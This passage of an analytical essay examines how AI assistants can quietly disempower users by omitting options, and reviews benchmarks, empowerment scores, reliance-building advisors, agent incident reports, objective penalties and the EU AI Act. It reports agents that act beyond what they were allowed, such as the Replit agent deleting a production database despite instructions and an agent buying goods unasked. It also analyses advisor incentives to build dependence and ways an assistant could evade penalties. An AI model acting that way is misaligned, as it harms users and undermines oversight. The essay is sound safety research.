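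Existing tests of how well assistants support human agency don't cover omitted options. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behaviour, and another deducted points from the replies for listed faults. Average scores ranged from 24% for clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

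Some of these behaviours would help the traveller, since an assistant that asks when she has to be home is less likely to leave out what she needs. But an assistant that shows her six trips and tells her the decision is hers might score well on deferring decisions, even though it has already made most of the decision by choosing those six. The misinformation test covers false claims in the user's message, so it wouldn't detect a false impression created by the assistant's menu.

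The scoring seems reasonable for what it covers. In a study with 468 people, the model's marks agreed with the average human mark better than individual people's marks did. But neither a person nor a model can deduct points for a missing night bus without knowing that it exists. Sturgeon and colleagues solve a similar problem in the misinformation test by giving the marker the false claim along with the reply. A test for a seventh behaviour could likewise give the marker a full list of options.

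They don't claim that the list of six behaviours is complete. Each of their tests consists of one message and one reply, so they want future tests to cover longer conversations. They also advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

### The missing catalogue

All of these tests require a list of what the assistant could have shown. For trains and buses, an auditor can use a timetable. But an open-ended assistant might suggest that the traveller phone a friend who lives nearby or share a taxi with other stranded passengers, and no catalogue lists every such option. Malthouse and colleagues point out that a language model has no inventory for an outsider to inspect.

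The auditor's choice of list affects the verdict. If the auditor uses the assistant's own list, an assistant whose list is very short will pass by showing all of it. If the list includes everything the traveller could conceivably do, every menu will fail. A list from an outside source also has gaps. The market research that Malthouse and colleagues relied on covers mostly leading brands, so a small firm that makes excellent drills could be missing from both the models' answers and the auditor's list.

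Asking a second assistant may not help much either, since some of the brands were missing from the answers of all six models. Auditors can also ask people to write down their own ideas before they see the menu. If the traveller writes "night bus" and the menu doesn't include one, the auditor has found an omission that matters to the traveller. But this method only detects missing options that people can think of without help, and they depend on the assistant most for the options they can't.

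## Constraints on how an assistant presents options

An audit finds the missing night bus only after some travellers have gone without it. A designer can act earlier by restricting how the assistant presents a list or by changing the objective that gives it a reason to hide options.

### A way past the menu

The simplest restriction is to require a "Show others" button. Suppose the assistant shows six of the traveller's twenty options, with β = 2, ζ = 2 and no discount for delay. A seventh button opens a list of the other fourteen. If she wants one of the six, her chance of picking it falls from 60% to 55%, because she sometimes presses the new button by mistake. If she wants the night bus, which is not among the six, she can now reach it by pressing the button. Once the list is open, she picks correctly from the fourteen 36% of the time.

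How often she presses the button depends on how much she expects from it. If the assistant models her as treating it as a sure step towards the bus, worth as much as the bus itself, she presses it 55% of the time and gets the bus 20% of the time. The score rises from 1.09 to 1.26 bits. If the assistant models her as valuing the button at 0.36, her chance of success on the next list, she presses it 26% of the time and gets the bus 9% of the time. The score falls to 0.96 bits. Heitzig and Potham don't discuss such a button. These figures come from extending their formula to an invented case, and nobody has tested them on an actual assistant.

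In the table, "average success" is her chance of getting what she wants if she is equally likely to want any of the twenty options.

| What she sees | Chance of each of the six | Chance of each of the other fourteen | Score | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty options | 28% | 28% | 0.65 bits | 28% |
| Six options only | 60% | 0% | 1.09 bits | 18% |
| Six and a button she treats as a sure step | 55% | 20% | 1.26 bits | 31% |
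| Six and a button she values at 0.36 | 55% | 9% | 0.96 bits | 23% |
| The same, but she can undo a mistaken press | 60% | 9% | 1.17 bits | 24% |

Whether the assistant prefers to include the button therefore depends on its model of the person. It prefers to include the button if she values it at more than about 0.71, and to leave it out otherwise. In either case, she is more likely to get what she wants with the button. Adding it can still lower the score, because squaring gives more weight to a small loss on six good chances than to fourteen new but poor ones. A designer should therefore require the button rather than leave the decision to the assistant.

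An easy way to undo a press would remove the conflict. If she notices a mistaken press at once and returns to the six options without penalty, her chance of picking each of them goes back to 60%, and the score rises even if she expects little from the button.

Using the button takes her an extra tap, and it doesn't help her if she never presses it. An assistant whose score falls when people use the button also has a reason to make it small or label it vaguely, so the designer has to specify its size and wording as well. The button can open only options that the assistant's model contains.

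Another restriction is that the traveller chooses before the assistant suggests anything. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model a person who picks the best action she can think of and then considers one suggestion. The more the suggestion improves on her own pick, the more likely she is to switch. Suppose β = 2 both when the traveller picks from all twenty options and when she decides whether to switch. A suggestion that is always wrong lowers her chance of getting what she wants from 28% to 25%, and one that is always right raises it to 91%. Bad advice after she has chosen does less harm than hiding fourteen options at random, which lowers her chance to 18%.

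However, she has to go through the long list first, which a short menu would have spared her. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant also infers the person's rewards and biases, so it does not help without guessing goals. They tested it in simulations, including one about planning a day trip. An assistant that could act as well as advise did better than one that only advised, but it lost some of the safety guarantees.

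### Controls that users lacked

Many products offer few options between handing over a task completely and switching the agent off. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In 81 of them, people couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control back to a human failed. In a different but overlapping group of 42, the people affected couldn't undo the result or get it put right.

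A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent allowed only to report would have returned a list. The same limit would help the traveller, because if the assistant may search but not book, she can still ask at the information desk before she pays for anything.

Telling the assistant to behave well is a weaker measure. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database although the customer had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is not a boundary but a request that the agent weighs against other requests. An instruction to "always show every option" would have the same weakness. The travel app would be safer if it displayed the full list itself, using code that the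 assistant can't change.

An undo button works only if what's needed to reverse the action is still available. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist, then reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. Similarly, the traveller can cancel a refundable train ticket at midnight, but that doesn't help her if the night bus has already left.

The counts describe what people reported, not how often each failure occurs. None of the 12 kinds of failure involves an assistant withholding options, which people would rarely notice and report. The study is therefore evidence that people lack controls over agents in general, but not that agents hide options.

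### What a person can secure whatever the advisor says

Controls help only if people use them, and people may use them less as they come to trust an assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies this problem mathematically, with an advisor that can talk but can't act.

He defines a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself. Take any utility function u, which is a way of scoring how good each outcome is. She chooses her best plan for u, and the advisor then sends whatever messages would hurt that plan most:

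W_u(x, ε) = max over her plans of min over the advisor's messages of her value under u

Here x is her situation and ε (epsilon) is her reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. The rest follows a plan that doesn't depend on the messages. Her power is the collection of these guaranteed values, one for every u. She has at least as much power in one situation as in another only if she can guarantee at least as much under every u. This comparison doesn't require estimating which goals she is likely to have.

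The definition assumes the advisor sends the worst possible messages, so it counts what the advisor could do to a person even if the advisor never does it. This is in line with Pettit's notion of domination. Oberman gives the example of a benevolent advisor that always recommends what the person was going to do anyway. The person's results don't get worse, but the more she follows the advice, the less she could secure if the advisor changed.

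Reliance changes from one round of conversation to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

A message adds to her reliance in proportion to η (eta), and reliance fades at the rate δ (delta). The advisor's reward is her approval, which rises with her reliance. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. If it builds reliance, it gives up some approval now and gains more later.

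In his worked example, reliance doesn't fade within a session. A reliance-building message loses the advisor 0.1 units of approval. If her reliance starts at zero, the message raises it to 0.01, which gains the advisor an extra 0.01 units in each later round. The advisor discounts approval by 5% per round. In a fifteen-round session, the gains over the fourteen rounds after the first message total 0.097 units, which is less than the loss. In a sixteen-round session, the gains over fifteen later rounds total 0.102 units. The advisor therefore does best if it never builds reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does build it in sixteen-round ones.

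The advisor builds very little reliance in the sixteen-round session, since a single message raises her reliance to only 1%. But by the same formulas, an advisor in an open-ended relationship would build reliance for 64 rounds, until she followed its advice 47% of the time. All the numbers are illustrative, so fifteen rounds isn't a safe limit for real products. The example shows that the length of a relationship can determine whether an advisor has a reason to make someone depend on it.

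One of the three safeguards Oberman compares is an outside cap, which keeps reliance on the advisor below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. In the worked example, a cap of 10% ensures that in each round the person can secure at least 90% of what she could achieve alone. But the cap doesn't undo earlier steering. In another example, the advisor can push the world into a bad state that nobody can leave. Even with a cap of 5%, an advisor that keeps pushing has a 92% chance of succeeding within 50 rounds. The cap also limits good advice as much as bad.

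A memory reset after a set number of rounds returns a user's reliance on the advisor to its starting level. If the sessions are short enough, the advisor has no incentive to build reliance. But the reset doesn't limit how much she relies on the advisor within a session, which may be a lot if she already trusts it at the start. She also loses the benefit of an advisor that remembers her.

A one-time certificate gives the least protection. A tester might confirm at launch that people mostly ignore the advisor, but the advisor's messages can change that later. Checking each message doesn't help either. The check Oberman analyses rejects a message only if it shifts behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, which no message can do, so every message passes.

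The same could happen with "Show others". A company might find at launch that travellers press the button often enough to make up for the short menu. After a year of good suggestions, they may have stopped pressing it, and the launch test would no longer be good evidence. This is an analogy, because Oberman's advisor maximizes approval, not empowerment. He also leaves out a common response to advice, which is using it to form a different plan. For example, a traveller who sees six trains on the menu might guess that buses are running too.

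### Comparing menus goal by goal

We can also apply Oberman's way of comparing situations to menus. He assumes that a person chooses as well as she can, so the full list is better for her than any shorter one. For a traveller who makes mistakes, we can compare her chance of attaining each goal separately. The menu of six gives her a better chance than the full list for six goals and a worse chance for the other fourteen, so neither ranks above the other. An assistant bound by this comparison couldn't count the short menu as an improvement.

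A designer could forbid the assistant from lowering the user's chance of attaining any goal. This rule would stop the assistant from hiding options but let it sort them, which raised the chance of attaining each goal from 28% to 33% in the earlier example. The assistant could also add a "Show others" button to a menu of six, provided that the user can undo a mistaken press.

But the rule would also stop the assistant from adding a twenty-first option to the full list, because her chance of picking each of the other twenty would fall from 28% to 27%. The rule therefore favors whichever list already exists. A looser rule could forbid only changes that reduce a goal's chance to zero. The assistant could then add options, but it could also put the night bus behind so many screens that she has a 1% chance of finding it. An intermediate limit would need to apply to the total loss since the original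 list, or the assistant could make a forbidden reduction in small steps.

A screen with room for only a few buttons cannot serve every goal well. Heitzig and Potham sketch a way to choose the buttons. The assistant sorts a person's possible goals into one group per button and finds the plan that serves each group best. It then moves each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This works well when the goals are broad, because one trip can satisfy both "home tonight" and "under 100 euros". But if each of the 32 outcomes of a booking form is a separate goal, three buttons let the person attain only three of them.

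### Changing the objective

The assistant still has a reason to work around these restrictions, so a designer may prefer to change what it maximizes or, more mildly, have it maximize less strictly. Heitzig and Potham's assistant already maximizes less strictly to guard against flaws in its score. However, this means it will disempower people more often, as measured by that score.

Suppose the assistant has to choose between the full list and one particular menu of six, and each option's long-term value equals its score. It picks the menu 58% of the time if β_r, which sets how strictly it maximizes, is 1, and 96% of the time if β_r is 10. But at β_r = 1, it would also choose an action that reduces the person's power by one bit a third of the time, so lowering β_r makes it hide options less often only by making all its choices less reliable.

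A penalty for false beliefs is more specific. The one that Heitzig and Potham suggest covers only beliefs about how other people will behave, but a designer could extend it to beliefs about whether the menu is complete. Suppose the traveller is 90% sure she is seeing every option. By the usual measure, the gap between her belief and the truth is log2 (1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. A penalty of just over 0.13 per bit would cancel the 0.44 bits that the assistant gains by showing her six options. But the assistant could avoid the penalty by writing "6 of 20 options" above the menu, which would correct her belief but still leave her unable to take the night bus.

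Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the assistant assume that it may break down and do nothing, or become corrupted and try to minimize people's power. Either assumption gives it a reason not to make people depend on it.

For example, suppose the assistant can replace the railway's list of twenty options with its own menu of six, but the traveller would be stuck at the airport (0 bits) if the assistant then broke down. If the assistant averages the scores, it will leave the railway's list in place only if it expects to break down at least 41% of the time. If it can show her six options and keep the railway's list as a backup, even a small risk of failure gives it a reason to do so. But it still has no reason to lengthen its own menu. The assumption therefore protects her during an outage but not on an ordinary evening when the assistant is working and she doesn't think of looking elsewhere.

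A penalty can also compare the traveller's position with what it would have been without the assistant. This idea comes from attainable utility preservation (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020), which penalizes a system for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Heitzig and Potham note that the method measures the system's own abilities, not a person's. A designer could instead apply it to the traveller's chance of attaining each goal and penalize only losses, because penalizing gains would discourage the assistant from helping.

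Compared with the full list, a menu of six takes away a 28% chance of reaching each of fourteen goals. The total loss is 3.9, where losing a goal the person was certain to reach would count as 1. At β = 2, a penalty of 0.14 bits per unit of loss would ensure that the assistant could not gain by shortening the list. This penalty is small for the protection it gives, though the designer would need to recalculate it for other lists and other people.

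The baseline is much harder to choose. It could instead be the two trains she might have heard about in a queue. She would pick correctly between those 88% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the full list reduces her chance of getting the train she wants more than a menu of six that includes both trains, to 28% rather than 60%. The night bus doesn't count, because she would never have heard of it.

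The baseline may also change over time. Oberman points out that people get worse at managing alone when they stop practising. If a designer keeps updating the baseline, a person who has forgotten how to read a timetable will get less protection than one who hasn't.

### Ignoring influence through the person's choice

A designer can also try to remove the assistant's incentive to influence a person's decisions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain how to find such incentives with the cause-and-effect diagrams described earlier. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt build on such diagrams in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They propose that a system should learn only from effects of its actions that don't pass through parts of the world it shouldn't use to reach its goals.

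For the travel assistant, the path to remove runs from the menu, through what the modelled traveller would choose, to the score. Without this path, the assistant scores every menu as if she had chosen from the full list, so every menu gets 0.65 bits. It gains nothing by hiding the night bus, but it loses nothing either, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule or the booking site's commissions could determine what she sees. The assistant also loses its reason to sort the list, since sorting helps her only by improving her choice.

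A narrower version could ignore only the menu's effect on her mistakes. The assistant would assume she picks correctly 28% of the time whatever the length of the list, and would count any goal she can't reach as lost. The menu of six would then score −1.09 bits and the full list 0.65, so the assistant would show everything. However, each extra option would raise the score without any deduction for the mistakes it causes, so the assistant would again have a reason to list every seat separately.

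The method therefore works best when people benefit from the system leaving something alone. A social media feed can ignore its effect on users' political opinions and still find posts they like. But a menu exists to help someone choose, so an assistant that ignores her choice cannot tell a helpful menu from a useless one.

### Telling people about it

Disclosure lets the assistant keep influencing people but requires it to tell them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, tested this using hypothetical advance directives with some answers preselected. Advance directives are documents in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told people about the defaults either before they filled in the form or afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's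 choices.

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found much the same in the seven experiments of *Ethically Deployed Defaults*. Disclosure changed how fair people thought the defaults were, but not how strongly the defaults affected them. The researchers argue that people don't know how to correct for the influence because they keep thinking mainly of reasons to accept the default. Asking people to state their preferences did reduce the effect. The researchers' explanation also fits the co-writing experiments, where warnings failed to protect people's opinions.

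These results suggest that an honest company can disclose a useful default and it will still work. But they also give little reason to expect that a notice will protect people. A travel app would do better to ask the traveller when she needs to be home before it shows her any options. That takes a little more of her time, and it means the assistant now relies on knowing her goals.

These experiments used defaults that people could see and change. A heading such as "6 of 20 options" gives the traveller new information, and may affect her more than a notice about a default she can already see. The heading is most likely to help if she can open the full list.

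### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act limits manipulation directly. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
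3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A short menu isn't subliminal, because the traveller can see it. Showing six options under the heading "Your options" could count as deceptive, but the word "purposefully" makes that harder to argue. A booking site that shows only the six trips with the highest commissions under that heading uses the deception to earn more. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no such purpose, since its score doesn't depend on whether the traveller knows about the missing options. A court might look at the company behind the assistant, which chose the heading and could have foreseen how people would read it.

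The other conditions on her decision are easier to meet. The law covers effects as well as objectives, so nobody has to show that the company intended to distort her choice. If she takes a morning train because she thinks there is no night bus, and she would have taken the bus had she known about it, she has made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

Most complaints about travel menus would probably fail the requirement of significant harm, since an unwanted night in a hotel is annoying but rarely a serious harm. The result could be different for an assistant that used the same method to shorten a list of medical treatments or ways to deal with a debt. The Act's preamble says that the company doesn't have to intend the harm, and that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't harmful manipulation in themselves.

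Even in a serious case, a company might avoid the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) by changing the menu's heading. A patient who reads "6 of 20 treatments" is no longer misled about how many there are, and the article doesn't separately require the company to let her see the other fourteen.
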